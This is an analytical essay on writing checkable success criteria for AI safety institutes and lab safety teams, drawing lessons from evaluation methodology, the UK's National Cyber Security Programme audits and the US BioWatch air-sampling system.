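# Setting success criteria for AI safety institutes and lab safety teams that can be checked later

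## What makes a success criterion checkable, and why it has to be set early

A success criterion is a statement of what would count as an organisation having done its job. It is checkable if someone wrote it down in advance and an outsider can later tell from evidence whether the organisation met it. This is fairly easy for an immunisation programme, because doctors have long agreed on what to count and why the injections work. It is much harder for organisations that work on AI safety, because their work is mostly meant to prevent things from happening.

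AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit hosted by the UK, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical bodies without regulatory powers, whose work centres on testing what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI researchers call such tests "evaluations", but in government the word means a study of whether a programme worked. Lab safety teams are groups inside AI companies that work to reduce the risks of the company's own models. OpenAI and DeepMind both had one by 2017, before the institutes existed.

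An AI safety institute or lab safety team can be very productive and still leave no way of telling whether anyone is safer. Between 21 May and 30 June 2026, the UK institute, AISI, posted a joint statement with Germany, an agreement with its Australian counterpart, parts of its own testing software, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, and a piece on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Looking back on an earlier year, AISI counted closer work with other countries and with Google DeepMind among its achievements. All of this may be excellent work, but to judge whether the institute succeeded, we would need to know what each item changed and how much change would have been enough. Somebody has to choose a number for "enough" before the results come in.

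### From money spent to harm avoided

Evaluators usually describe a public programme as a chain of inputs, outputs, outcomes and impact. Inputs are resources such as money, staff and equipment. Outputs are what the body running the programme produces, such as a report, a test or a tool. Outcomes are the changes the body is aiming for in what other people do or in the state of the world. Impact is the long-term result.

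Suppose an institute gets two weeks to test a company's unreleased model. The inputs are the testers' salaries, some computing power and access to the model. The output is a report describing a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to help plan an attack on a hospital's computers when it would otherwise refuse. The outcome is that the developer fixes the flaw and the phrasing no longer works on release day. The impact is that criminals disrupt fewer hospitals than they otherwise would. The institute can count the output on the day it sends the report. Someone has to test the model again to establish the outcome. The impact consists of attacks that never took place, so perhaps nobody will ever observe it directly.

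A theory of change is a written version of this chain that includes the reasons for expecting each step to lead to the next. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British departments, includes assumptions between the links in its model diagram. These cover who takes up what the programme offers, how their behaviour changes, and whether the change brings the expected benefit. In the hospital example, the assumptions would be, roughly, that the developer reads the report in time to act on it, that the fix covers the whole family of phrasings and not just the one in the report, and that attackers don't simply switch to another model with weaker safeguards. The guidance also recommends writing out all the reasons why the steps might fail. This is especially worth doing for an AI institute because, if attackers can switch freely, the institute could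 have a perfect record on outputs and outcomes but almost no impact.

Three more terms matter for judging the chain. A baseline is the measured state before the body began or acted, such as how many flaws of this kind reached the public in the year before the institute started testing. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the body. People easily confuse the two. If developers are getting better at finding their own flaws anyway, fewer flaws will reach the public than at baseline, even if the institute contributed nothing. A proxy measure is something countable that stands in for an outcome nobody can measure directly. For example, the number of hours a skilled tester needs to get past a model's safeguards can be a proxy for the risk of misuse.

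The counterfactual is the hardest of these to get. The usual method is to compare the people or places a programme reached with similar ones it did not. This requires a fair comparison group, enough data, and an effect large enough to detect. DSIT, the UK science and technology department that AISI belongs to, acknowledges in its evaluation strategy (DSIT, 2025) that science programmes often fail to meet these conditions because samples are small, results can take decades, and the links between spending and benefit are indirect. The problem is probably worse for an AI institute than for most programmes, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models and there is no similar group of companies that the institute does not affect.

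For programmes like this, which adapt as they go and operate in changing conditions, the UK Government points departments to theory-based evaluation. The evaluator goes through the theory of change link by link, looks for evidence that each step took place, and considers rival explanations. In the hospital example, the evaluator might look for records showing that the developer first learned of the flaw from the institute's report. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide but still useful, and it is available only if somebody wrote the links down and kept the records.

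### Evaluability assessment

Evaluators ran into these difficulties long before AI. In the 1960s the US government started large programmes on poverty, education, housing and health care, then paid for studies of whether they worked. Trevisan and Huang (2003), in *Evaluability Assessment*, report that the studies yielded little. Programmes had goals that nobody could measure, or no clear account of how their activities would lead to results, and evaluators sometimes struggled to identify the official in charge. In response, Joseph Wholey of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, developed evaluability assessment, a check to run before commissioning a full evaluation.

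Most aid agencies define evaluability as the extent to which a programme can be evaluated "in a reliable and credible fashion". In *Planning Evaluability Assessments* (2013), a review of 133 documents for the UK's aid ministry, DFID, Rick Davies splits it into two parts. A programme is evaluable in principle if its design is clear enough to test, and evaluable in practice if the data exist and someone can supply them. An AI institute with a clear theory of change but no right to see developers' records would be evaluable in principle but not in practice.

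Leviton, Khan and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluability Assessment to Improve Public Health Policies, Programs, and Practices*, give Wholey's procedure in six steps:

1. Involve the people who will use the findings. The assessor works out who would act on a verdict (a minister, a budget committee, the programme's own director) and gets them to commit to the exercise.
2. Clarify the intended programme. The assessor reads the founding documents, interviews the people with a stake in the programme, and draws the chain from inputs to outcomes. They see the drawing, object to it, and the assessor redraws it.
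3. Explore what the programme does in reality, by watching it at work and talking to a small sample of staff or clients.
4. Agree on changes to the activities or the goals, where the work as it stands could not plausibly lead to the goals as written.
5. Compare possible designs for an evaluation.
6. Agree on which questions have priority and what use the answers will have.

Leviton and colleagues add that, in practice, assessors go back through these steps several times. The core of the method is judging whether this amount of money and this kind of activity could plausibly bring about that result in the time available. Leviton and colleagues describe a small programme that taught schoolchildren what the organs of the body do, on the theory that the children would then look after them. Four students assessed it as a class assignment. The manager saw the programme as health education, the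 teachers saw it as help with the science curriculum, and the funder saw it as good publicity. The students concluded that it might help with the curriculum and publicity but was not a plausible way of changing how children live.

A case closer to AI safety comes from Georgia, where six universities ran a joint programme to turn research into economic growth. According to Trevisan and Huang, the programme had operated for several years without a formal evaluation plan or wide agreement on its objectives. When assessors interviewed the participants, they found that the universities wanted more research, while the businesses wanted products they could sell. Significant results took 7 to 15 years to appear. People can honestly disagree about whether such a programme succeeded.

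The method is cheap. The US National Institute of Justice spends one to five days on such a check before committing to an evaluation that typically costs between $500,000 and $1.5 million. DFID's desk-based versions cost about £4,000 on average. DFID found only limited systematic evidence that the method works, and its case for using it is that even a modest improvement in the later evaluation would cover the low cost. This seems fair, although few of the early American assessments were followed by an evaluation. Use of the method also depended heavily on Wholey, who promoted it from inside the federal health department. American agencies carried out more than 50 assessments in the late 1970s and 1980s. Leviton and colleagues report that after he left government, researchers could find only eight between 1986 and 2000.

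### What governments require before a programme starts

Much of Wholey's thinking has since become official guidance. The UK Government expects a department to plan a programme's evaluation in stages as it applies for money. In the strategic business case, which comes first, the department decides how large an evaluation the programme deserves, estimates what data and budget it will need, and considers whether to run a pilot. The outline business case adds the evaluation's objectives, likely users and timetable. By the full business case, the department should have a first set of evaluation questions and know who is responsible for getting data from its partners.

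DSIT also expects programmes to set aside roughly 1 to 10 per cent of their budget for evaluation, with a lower share for very expensive ones, and it decided to require an outside steering group for the evaluation of any programme above £40 million. Araujo and colleagues put the UK institute's funding at £100 million, so even the bottom of that range would be £1 million. In the US, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires the large federal departments to publish the questions they intend to answer with evidence, write a yearly evaluation plan and appoint an evaluation officer.

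These rules ensure that there is a plan, a budget and some data, but do less to ensure that there is a pass mark. British guidance favours SMART objectives (specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and timebound), which covers the measure and the date. A department could meet all five criteria without specifying who decides whether it met the objective, what that person may look at, or what happens if the department changes the objective halfway through.

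The institute itself shows how evaluation can start late. By February 2025, DSIT had commissioned an evaluation of AISI's first two years, covering how well the organisation had matured and its early effect on AI safety worldwide. The institute was by then fifteen months old, so unless somebody had recorded the starting position in 2023, the evaluators would have to reconstruct it.

### The seven parts of a checkable criterion

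Based on the evaluation literature and the gaps in the official rules, a criterion needs seven things: a measure, a baseline, a threshold, a date, a judge, access to data, and a rule for revisions. The last four form a resolution rule, an advance agreement about who will decide, on what evidence, and by when.

One of the aims on AISI's website is "Working with AI developers to ensure responsible development". This is fine as a job description but doesn't work as a success criterion, because a single meeting with one developer would arguably meet it, yet no amount of work would definitely meet it. The table shows a checkable version, with invented numbers, for an institute that tests models before release.

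| Part | What it settles | The aim rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What someone counts | Of the serious safeguard flaws that the institute reports before a model's release, and that the developer had not already logged, the share that no longer work on release day |
| Baseline | The value before the period begins | The same share for models released in 2026: 50% |
| Threshold | The value that counts as success | At least 80%, out of at least 20 flaws |
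| Date | The period, and the day of the verdict | Models released in 2028; verdict by 31 March 2029 |
| Judge | Who decides | Three outside security researchers, chosen by the national audit office, with no income from the institute or the developers since 2025 |
| Access to data | What the judge may see | The institute's reports and retests, and the developers' own logs of flaws; if a developer refuses, its flaws count as unfixed |
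| Rule for revisions | How the wording may change | Only before the period it covers, with published reasons; the judge also scores the original version |

"Serious" would need its own definition, such as a flaw that gets the model to answer at least half of a fixed list of forbidden requests.

The clause about the developer's own log accounts for what would have happened without the institute, and it can change the result. Suppose the institute reports 25 flaws and 20 of them no longer work on release day. That is 80 per cent, which meets the target. Only a judge with access to the logs can see that the developers had already found four of the 20 fixed flaws themselves. Excluding those four leaves 16 out of 21, or 76 per cent, which misses the target.

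This criterion has two obvious weaknesses. An institute that wanted to reach 80 per cent could choose to report flaws that are easy to fix, since people tend to distort a measure once decisions depend on it (Campbell's law). The criterion also covers only the outcome, so the institute could meet it in full while attacks on hospitals increased. But the wording is specific enough for a critic to identify these faults, which would be difficult with the original sentence.

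### Why early

If the institute waited until 2029 to write this criterion, it could not get past the second row of the table. Somebody would have needed to test the 2026 models on release day, and outsiders can't test a model that its developer has since withdrawn. More generally, the UK Government says that a department may have to collect baseline data or find a comparison group before a programme starts, because otherwise nobody can estimate the counterfactual, and the organisations that hold the records may not outlive the programme. DFID cites a 2012 Dutch review which found that two thirds of the evaluations of private-sector aid programmes were unusable, partly because of missing baselines, vague objectives and a lack of clear indicators. Assessing evaluability just before the evaluation can save the cost of a pointless study, but, as staff at the European Bank for Reconstruction and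 Development put it in a paper that DFID quotes, by then it is "too late to do anything to change the reality".

People also rewrite goals to fit results. Leviton and colleagues, who had conducted more than 100 evaluability assessments between them, report that evaluators with disappointing findings are all too often told that they misunderstood the programme or measured something irrelevant to its real purpose. They recommend keeping a paper trail of what each party said it wanted and when, which makes what they call "revisionist games" much harder to play. Their account comes from practitioners who have faced this complaint, and it doesn't show how often the complaint was justified. Sometimes the evaluator really has misunderstood the programme, and a dated record helps then too, because a third party can see which side has changed its position.

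Changes also come from above. The UK institute has had four names in under two years. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, was the Frontier AI Taskforce by September and the AI Safety Institute by November, and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. The international network it helped to launch has also changed its name, and both have dropped the word "safety". A new name need not mean new work, but it makes it easy to say later that an old target belonged to a different organisation.

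An institute that waits for its mandate to settle before setting criteria will have no record of what it was trying to do in the meantime, and a mandate that keeps changing may never settle. There is still some case for waiting, because a criterion set in the first month may well turn out to be a bad one. The UK Government accepts that evaluation questions will evolve, and it recommends a period of small trials before a final verdict where a policy is new and uncertain. The revision rule may seem a burden to some institutions at first, but after the first change of minister it is the only way to tell whether a changed criterion is a correction or an excuse.

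The remaining reason to set criteria early is that people's incentives change. In a body's first months nobody knows whether the verdict will be good or bad, so nobody has much to gain from a lenient judge or a low threshold. A few years on, budgets, careers and reputations depend on the verdict. The evaluation literature covers evaluators more than programme staff, but the mechanism looks the same. DFID recommends that independent third parties carry out evaluability assessments, rather than project managers or the firm that hopes to do the evaluation, because a firm may play down the difficulties to avoid losing the contract. Davies did find one company that examined an evaluation it was due to carry out and reported that the work would not be feasible. The company lost nothing by reporting this because it held a larger contract covering a range of projects.

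## The UK National Cyber Security Programme, 2011 to 2021

Britain's effort to protect itself from computer attacks is probably the closest public precedent for an AI safety institute. It aimed to prevent harm from a fast-changing technology, much of the work was secret, and part of the money went on founding a new technical body. It ran for ten years as two consecutive programmes, with budgets of £860 million and £1.3 billion. Officials drew up hundreds of metrics, but the published record doesn't show how many of their aims they met.

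### The first programme

The Cabinet Office ran the first programme from April 2011 to March 2016. It had four broad objectives, one of which was to make the UK "one of the most secure places in the world to do business". Officials broke these down into 21 strategic benefits and then into 55 measurable ones, and they monitored 256 metrics with a special tracking tool.

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in its *Update on the National Cyber Security Programme* (2014) that the Cabinet Office could not yet demonstrate a clear link between the programme's many outputs and an overall picture of benefits. The auditors otherwise thought well of the programme, which passed most of the ordinary tests of good management. Spending in the third year was within 1 per cent of budget, a government review had rated successful delivery "highly likely", and 34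 people involved with the programme, 14 of them in government, gave it an average of 3.5 out of 5 for value for money. The auditors also accepted that it is inherently difficult to measure how safe a country is in cyberspace.

The Cabinet Office could have fixed this when the programme ended, but it did not carry out a robust review of what had worked, so the next programme had no solid baseline. The cyber security official Ciaran Martin said this account was incomplete in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), the transcript of a hearing before the MPs who scrutinise public spending. He said officials had looked hard at the evidence in 2015 and concluded that they had relied too much on companies voluntarily sharing information about attacks. The change of policy that followed makes this believable. But an informal review is of little use to a later evaluator, who needs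 the figures from the time.

### Twelve outcomes

In November 2016 the UK government published a new five-year strategy with £1.9 billion behind it, including the £1.3 billion for the second programme. The strategy had 12 "strategic outcomes", all of equal priority. Three of them show the difficulty:

- Partnerships with industry mean that "large-scale phishing and malware attacks are no longer effective". (Phishing is tricking people into giving away information or clicking on a harmful link. Malware is harmful software.)
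- Government computer systems will be "as secure as possible" from the day they are first used.
- In cyber security research and development, the UK is "universally acknowledged as a global leader".

No evidence could settle whether any of these outcomes was met. Phishing costs little, so a campaign can be profitable even if it fools only one recipient in 100,000, and the government gave no rate below which it would call an attack ineffective. A minister could therefore claim success after any fall in numbers, and a critic could claim failure by pointing to any victim. An official could defend "as secure as possible" by saying that nobody could have closed the remaining holes with the money and equipment available. The research outcome is instead too easy to refute, because "universally" is false if a single expert prefers another country's research.

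The auditors could not see how the government could assess another outcome, that the UK would be more secure "as a result of" products having security built in and switched on. The government could count such products, but it would also have to show that they, rather than something else, had made the country safer.

Each chapter of the strategy also had a list headed "Measuring success", but these lists supplied little of the missing detail. One entry was that the UK would be "harder to 'phish'", and another was that fraud would stay within "acceptable risk parameters", which the list did not define. A third was better because it had a threshold and a date: the majority of commodity products and services available in the UK in 2021 would have their security settings on by default, or security integrated into their design. A researcher could have bought a few hundred products and checked,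 but the criterion still needed a definition of "commodity" and someone to carry out the check.

The deadline for the outcomes was also unclear. In April 2019, MPs asked how many of the 12 outcomes the government had meant to achieve by 2021. Madeleine Alessandri, the deputy national security adviser, said she imagined her predecessors had hoped to achieve all of them, but added that the strategy was never expected to meet them all by then. Tom McDonald of the National Audit Office told the MPs that only two of the 12 had specific objectives for 2021 and the rest were open-ended.

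### The audit of 2019

The National Audit Office published *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* in March 2019, three years into the five-year programme. It traced many of the programme's problems to the order in which the government had set it up. The Treasury set the funding in 2015, before the strategy existed. The Cabinet Office never wrote a business case for the whole programme and never worked out whether £1.9 billion was enough to achieve the 12 outcomes.

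In the first two years the Treasury lent or moved £169 million, 37 per cent of the planned funding, to other work. Of this, £100 million was a loan for counter-terrorism, and £69 million went permanently to two government IT projects. The auditors thought that the missing business case and the thin evidence from the first programme had made it harder to argue for keeping the money. Officials later told MPs that the delay had been useful because it gave them time to test new ideas. It may have been useful for that, but they did not use the time to work out how to measure results.

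In the programme's first two years, its team relied on officials to rate the risks to each outcome as red, amber or green, with little evidence behind the ratings. The strategy had set out 48 measures of success, and by July 2018 the government was tracking 17 of them. The programme had no overall performance framework until 2018. The new framework had 326 metrics, 70 more than the first programme, but nobody was measuring 107 of them, either because officials distrusted the evidence or because they planned to use the metric later. The auditors found that 14 per cent of the planned measures of impact were quantitative, 20 per cent were qualitative and 23 per cent were colour ratings by an official. They classed another 42 per cent as "no measures".

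The Cabinet Office had high confidence that it would achieve one of the strategy's 12 outcomes by 2021, the one on managing cyber incidents. For national security reasons, the auditors could not publish the government's assessments of the other 11. For ten of these, they could publish only how confident officials were in their own evidence, which was moderate for four and low for six. Three months earlier, it had been "very low" for five of those six. The remaining outcome, on understanding the threat, was too sensitive for the auditors to publish even the confidence level.

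The ratings for individual projects were much better. Every project was on track under three of the programme's 12 objectives, and at least 80 per cent were on track under eight more. Both sets of ratings could be accurate, because departments had reduced the scope of some projects. The auditors noted that the smaller projects were enough to meet the programme's lowered objectives but made the strategy's outcomes harder to reach. If an independent judge had also scored the original versions, as the revision rule for a checkable criterion requires, the gap would have been visible from the start.

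### The committee's verdict and the government's reply

At the hearing, officials defended themselves mainly by arguing that prevention is hard to measure. Alessandri asked how anyone can know what their spending has prevented. Sir Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service, warned against aiming only at what can be measured. He said that officials who relied on evidence would never have created the National Cyber Security Centre, because no other country had anything like it.

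These are reasonable points, and they apply to AI safety too. But McDonald rightly replied that much of the work was not new. The government had been paying for work on cyber crime and on protecting critical infrastructure since the first programme, so by 2016 there should have been some evidence about it. Sedwill's argument also covers only the decision to found the centre, and a government can act on judgement alone and still write down what it expects to happen.

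The committee reported in June 2019, and WiredGov's *National Cyber Security Strategy needs long-term plan* reprints its conclusions. The MPs found that the Cabinet Office could not show how its approach was delivering value for money. It could not say how many outcomes it had meant to achieve by 2021, or what share of the strategy the programme was supposed to deliver. It had also promised annual progress reports but had not published any.

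The government accepted all five of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2019). It promised a single business case for any future programme and a letter by November on its use of evidence. The second promise had a date and a recipient, and the committee's *Cyber security in the UK inquiry* (2019) lists a letter from the Cabinet Office dated 4 November. The government committed to less on the recommendation that mattered most for judging the programme later. The MPs wanted to know what the strategy should deliver by March 2021 and where it was likely to fall short. The government said it would not release full details of the risks and gaps, for national security reasons, and would not break down the published costs of its future plans.

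### Active Cyber Defence

One part of the programme did produce results that outsiders could examine. The National Cyber Security Centre opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, with Martin as its chief executive. It ran automated protections called Active Cyber Defence, which blocked fake government emails, stopped public bodies' computers from connecting to harmful websites, and got such sites taken down. The centre tried the tools on government systems first, and the Cabinet Office provided more money when the tools worked.

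The figures below come from the auditors, except for those in the last row, which Martin gave to the MPs. HMRC is the British tax authority, which fraudsters often impersonate.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK share of global phishing | 5.3% (June 2016) | 2.2% (December 2018) | Whether phishing from the UK fell or phishing elsewhere grew |
| Average time to close a website impersonating government | 42 hours (2016) | 9 hours (2019) | How many people the site deceives in nine hours |
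| Connections to malicious websites blocked | 7 million (2017) | 54 million (2018) | Whether attacks increased or the service covered more computers |
| HMRC's rank among the world's most imitated brands | 16th (at the time of the pilot) | 146th (February 2019) | Whether criminals moved on to other brands |

The centre also blocked 54.5 million fake emails in 2017–18. How effective this was depends on how many the criminals sent: the tool stopped nine in ten if they sent 60 million, but fewer than one in ten if they sent 600 million. The count also needs a definition. Martin told the MPs that in the first full year the centre had collected half a billion fake emails from people pretending to be HMRC alone, about nine times the auditors' figure for the whole of government. Presumably the two figures cover different periods or measure different things.

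This is what the auditors meant when they wrote that Active Cyber Defence had measurable results but was "still developing a baseline" for its impact on the overall problem. The phishing figure has the same weakness, although it has a starting value. If phishing worldwide had grown 2.4 times while phishing from the UK stayed level, the UK's share would still have fallen from 5.3 to 2.2 per cent. The figure also measures only attacks that come from the UK, although people in Britain receive attacks from other countries too.

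The HMRC ranking is more convincing because all the brands on the list face roughly the same criminals. The others serve as a crude comparison group, and a general fall in fraud would not have moved HMRC down 130 places. But HMRC's fall in the ranking doesn't show that fewer people lost money. Once the centre was blocking their emails, criminals set up fake government websites to send them from, and the centre had to build a second tool to deal with those.

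Broader crime figures were mixed. The auditors cited a crime survey in which computer misuse in England and Wales fell by about 1.2 million incidents over the three years to 2018. At the hearing, the MP Layla Moran cited banking industry figures showing that card fraud had risen in 2018, and Martin replied that much of this crime and much of the stolen data is global. Neither trend can be attributed to the centre. Still, Active Cyber Defence was far easier to assess than the rest of the strategy, because each tool did one specific thing and someone had recorded a baseline at or near the start. The only thing missing was a target. Nobody appears to have said in 2016 what share of global phishing would count as success, so 2.2 per cent is an improvement but can't be judged a success or a failure.

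### After 2019

The government began publishing progress reports in May 2019. The second, the Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Security Strategy 2016* (2020), came out in November 2020, four months before the strategy ended. The page that carries both, the Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Security Strategy 2016 to 2021* (2019), lists no later report, so it has no final score for the 12 outcomes.

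The 2020 report is largely a list of activities. In it, the Cabinet Office called the UK "a hard target for all forms of aggression in cyberspace". It reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had dealt with more than 700 incidents that year, and that a new service for reporting suspicious emails had received 2.3 million reports in four months. Some figures have a proper baseline. For example, all 43 police forces in England and Wales now had a specialist cyber crime unit, whereas only 32 per cent had previously had any such capability.

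But the intended outcome for that chapter was that the impact of cyber crime on the UK would be "significantly reduced". The Cabinet Office reported that police operations against criminals had more than doubled to over 1,000, but gave no figure for the amount of cyber crime or the damage it did. In 2019 the government had told the auditors that it was unlikely to meet its ambition on cyber crime by 2021. The 2020 chapter neither repeats nor withdraws that forecast.

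The next strategy, the UK government's *National Cyber Strategy* of 2022, dropped the word "security" from its title and used the term "cyber power". It replaced the 12 outcomes with five "pillars", divided into numbered objectives. The section on measuring success takes up about two of the more than 220 pages in the large-print edition. Annual reporting continued, and the first report on the new strategy, the government's *National Cyber Strategy 2022*, appeared about 18 months after the strategy itself.

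The National Audit Office returned to the subject in *Government cyber resilience* (2025), and the MPs followed in May of that year. According to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*, the committee found a "significant gap" between the threat and the government's response, and concluded that even when departments detected an attack, they could not respond and recover well enough. Officials do not dispute this, and Michael Brunton-Spall, the government's deputy chief information security officer, has since told a parliamentary committee that the public sector faces "critically high" risks and has "extremely low levels of resilience".

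The 2016 strategy set the outcome that government systems would be "as secure as possible" from the day they were first used. Four years after the strategy ended, there is still no way to mark that outcome as met or missed, even with an audit, a parliamentary report and a frank official to draw on. The strategy may well have failed to protect government systems, but a defender could reply that the weak systems are old ones, that the threat has grown, and that resilience would be lower still without the programme. Brunton-Spall did mention that the threat had changed significantly over the last few years.

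### What carries over to AI institutes

Secrecy is the part of the British case that applies most directly to AI institutes. An institute that finds a way to get help with a biological weapon from a model can't publish the details, and it will also hold developers' commercial secrets. In the British programme, secrecy kept the public from seeing the government's assessments, but it was not the main reason the evidence behind them was weak. Only 1 per cent of the planned measures of impact were classified, compared with the 42 per cent for which there was no measure.

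There is also a partial way around the secrecy. In 2014 the auditors could not comment publicly on some classified spending, but they read the files and interviewed staff for their own assurance. An AI institute could give a judge with security clearance the same access and let the judge publish only whether each criterion was met or missed. If even that would help an attacker find a flaw, the judge could withhold the verdict until developers had fixed the flaw or withdrawn the model.

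AI safety institutes also face changing threats. A target for fake emails would have become much less useful once criminals switched to fake websites, and a target tied to one way of tricking a chatbot could go out of date even faster. The auditors suggested mixing shorter programmes with longer investments in areas such as skills. For an AI institute, this probably means criteria that last a year or two for particular kinds of attack, and longer-lasting criteria for things that change more slowly, such as whether developers fix the problems it reports.

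Sedwill was right that the National Cyber Security Centre had no precedent to copy. That is a good excuse for a rough first set of criteria, but it no longer holds by the second funding round, when the body can use its own past as a baseline if it kept records.

An AI institute should need far fewer than 326 metrics, because it is a single body with a narrower job than the British programme, which had 12 objectives spread across five lead organisations. But institutes also face disadvantages. Cyber attacks happen every day, and in a 2018 government survey 43 per cent of British businesses reported a breach in the previous year, so it was possible to build a baseline for ordinary attacks. This is harder for the disasters that AI institutes most want to prevent, which are rare or have never happened. The National Cyber Security Centre could also act directly, by blocking an email or having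 a website removed, whereas an institute without regulatory powers has to persuade a company to change its model. And the National Audit Office has a legal right to examine government departments and the bodies they fund. Most AI developers are neither, so an auditor would need a company's permission to check whether it had acted on an institute's warning.

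## BioWatch, the US system for detecting biological attacks

BioWatch is a network of air samplers in more than 30 US metropolitan areas, run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Like AI safety institutes, it guards against an event that may never happen. Even without an attack, DHS could have judged the system by tests, and it paid for quite a few, but in the first 12 years it never wrote down how well the system had to perform.

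### From air filter to alarm

In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five. President Bush announced BioWatch in his 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had samplers in 20 metropolitan areas. It did this by adapting equipment already used for other air monitoring. In 2005 it added ten more areas and some indoor samplers. The fullest public account is *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. By then the network had about 600 samplers and cost nearly $87 million a year.

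Each sampler draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A worker then collects the filter by hand and takes it to a public health laboratory, which can take four hours. The laboratory needs up to eight more hours to test for the DNA of five dangerous agents using PCR, which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. Staff first run one test per agent. If a test is positive, they run several more that look for other stretches of the same agent's DNA, and if those are positive too, the laboratory declares an alarm.

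All this takes 12 to 36 hours from when the agent reaches the filter. DHS's two-page programme summary, *BioWatch* (2026), gives 8 to 12 hours, but that figure leaves out the time the filter spends in the sampler.

An alarm shows only that an agent's genetic material was on a filter. A local committee of health officials and emergency services then works with DHS to determine whether anyone is in danger. BioWatch raised 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none of them caused by an attack or a threat to public health. All of them involved tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*. Scientists attributed most of them to a harmless relative of *F. tularensis* that lives in the environment and that nobody had much reason to look for before BioWatch.

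In GAO's data, yearly alarms peaked at 31 in 2007 and fell to five in 2012 and none in 2013 or 2014. DHS had stopped testing for *Brucella* in 2008, and in 2011 and 2012 it introduced new DNA tests and a stricter rule for calling a result positive. The alarm count alone can't show whether the system became more accurate or just less sensitive. The stricter rule allows fewer rounds of DNA copying, which generally makes a test more likely to miss small amounts of a real agent.

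### A goal without a pass mark

DHS officials told the auditors that BioWatch was meant to detect catastrophic attacks, and could do so. They defined these as attacks that make at least 10,000 people ill. This goal is better than most of the British cyber outcomes because it includes a number, but it doesn't specify what share of such attacks the system must detect or how sensitive each sampler must be to achieve that.

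Engineers call these figures technical performance requirements, and DHS, in its own guidance, expected programmes to have them before testing. Suppose a test shows that a sampler detects a certain concentration of spores nine times out of ten. That result could be excellent or useless, depending on how thin the cloud from a catastrophic attack would be by the time it reached the nearest sampler. Officials confirmed to GAO that they had never developed such requirements, so GAO concluded that the test results could not show whether the system was good enough.

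The table gives the four main tests, followed by two weaker checks.

| Test | What it measured | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system in a chamber (2013) | The lowest concentration the system could detect | Testers used killed agents, and only four of the five. They did not add smoke or dust, or check whether samples decay on the filter |
| Filter washing and DNA extraction (2013) | How much material survives each step | The same four killed agents, and results for parts may not carry over to the whole |
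| Air collection (2010) | The share of particles that the filter traps and gives up again | The only microbe was a stand-in for anthrax, and testers tried few combinations of temperature and humidity |
| DNA tests (several years) | The smallest detectable amount of DNA, and whether the tests ignore harmless organisms | No air samples, and only the organisms on a fixed list |
| Outdoor release | Whether the system could detect a harmless microbe in open air | One microbe, which needed a special DNA test, and no systematic range of concentrations |
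| Filters "spiked" with killed agents (ongoing) | Whether laboratories find the agent on a dirty filter | One concentration, with a benchmark taken from the system's own past results |

DHS could not have avoided all of these gaps. Nobody can release live anthrax in a city, and in 2015 no chamber was both big enough for the equipment and secure enough for the live agents. But in 2004 a National Research Council committee had recommended testing with killed relatives of the real agents, which testers can use in more realistic settings. DHS said it had followed the committee's approach, yet its main sensitivity test did not use killed relatives.

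The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed BioWatch in 2011. According to GAO, they questioned whether the system could detect attacks and whether its alarms were reliable, and they found that it had been rolled out too quickly for enough testing. They also saw considerable uncertainty about how likely a biological attack was.

DHS officials said computer models linked the test results to their claim about catastrophic attacks. Sandia National Laboratories had simulated many attacks, but on imaginary networks with every sampler in the best possible place. Separate models, which DHS used to choose sites for real samplers, did include a measured sensitivity. That figure came from a 2004 test that covered only one agent and used an older version of the system.

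The site models also scored the network on a different scale from DHS's goal, which was a probability of detecting catastrophic attacks. DHS preferred a measure called "fraction of population protected", which gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. That weighting is reasonable for a health programme, but it can produce a very different score. Suppose one simulated attack infects 120,000 people and four others infect 20,000 each. If the network detects only the largest, it scores 60 per cent on this kind of measure, because that attack accounts for 120,000 of the 200,000 victims. But all five attacks are catastrophic by DHS's definition and the network missed four of them, so its probability of detection is 20 per cent.

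DHS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected some of the findings behind them. In its reply, which GAO reprints, the department said that the population measure did link the tests to the goal. Officials had earlier declined to explain to the auditors how a given score translated into types and sizes of attack. DHS also offered its existing test results as "baseline performance requirements" for future technology. Judging the current system by these requirements would be circular, because they come from its own test results. GAO eventually closed the recommendation on requirements as "Not Implemented".

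### Staging the missing event

Years without an attack don't show whether BioWatch can detect one. If someone had switched off every pump in 2003, the network would still have missed no attacks in a decade when none occurred, just like a perfect network. A long quiet period does put a rough limit on how common attacks are, but that is information about attackers, not about the detector. BioWatch might also have deterred some attackers, but only because they believed it worked, so a broken network with the same reputation would have deterred them just as well.

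The false alarms are slightly better evidence. DHS cited BioWatch's "proven operational success" in detecting airborne organisms, and the alarms show that the full process, from street sampling to laboratory testing, can detect a bacterium's DNA in city air. But nobody knows how much of the bacterium was in the air on those days, or how often the system missed it.

The remaining evidence has to come from staged events, with a different kind for each step of the response. Suppose the cloud from a catastrophic attack has a 70 per cent chance of reaching a sampler at a detectable concentration. If it does, the system has a 90 per cent chance of raising the alarm, and officials, once alerted, have an 80 per cent chance of acting in time. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50 per cent. Raising the chance of an alarm to 99 per cent would increase the total only to 55 per cent,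 so a programme that tests only its laboratories could easily spend money where it adds little.

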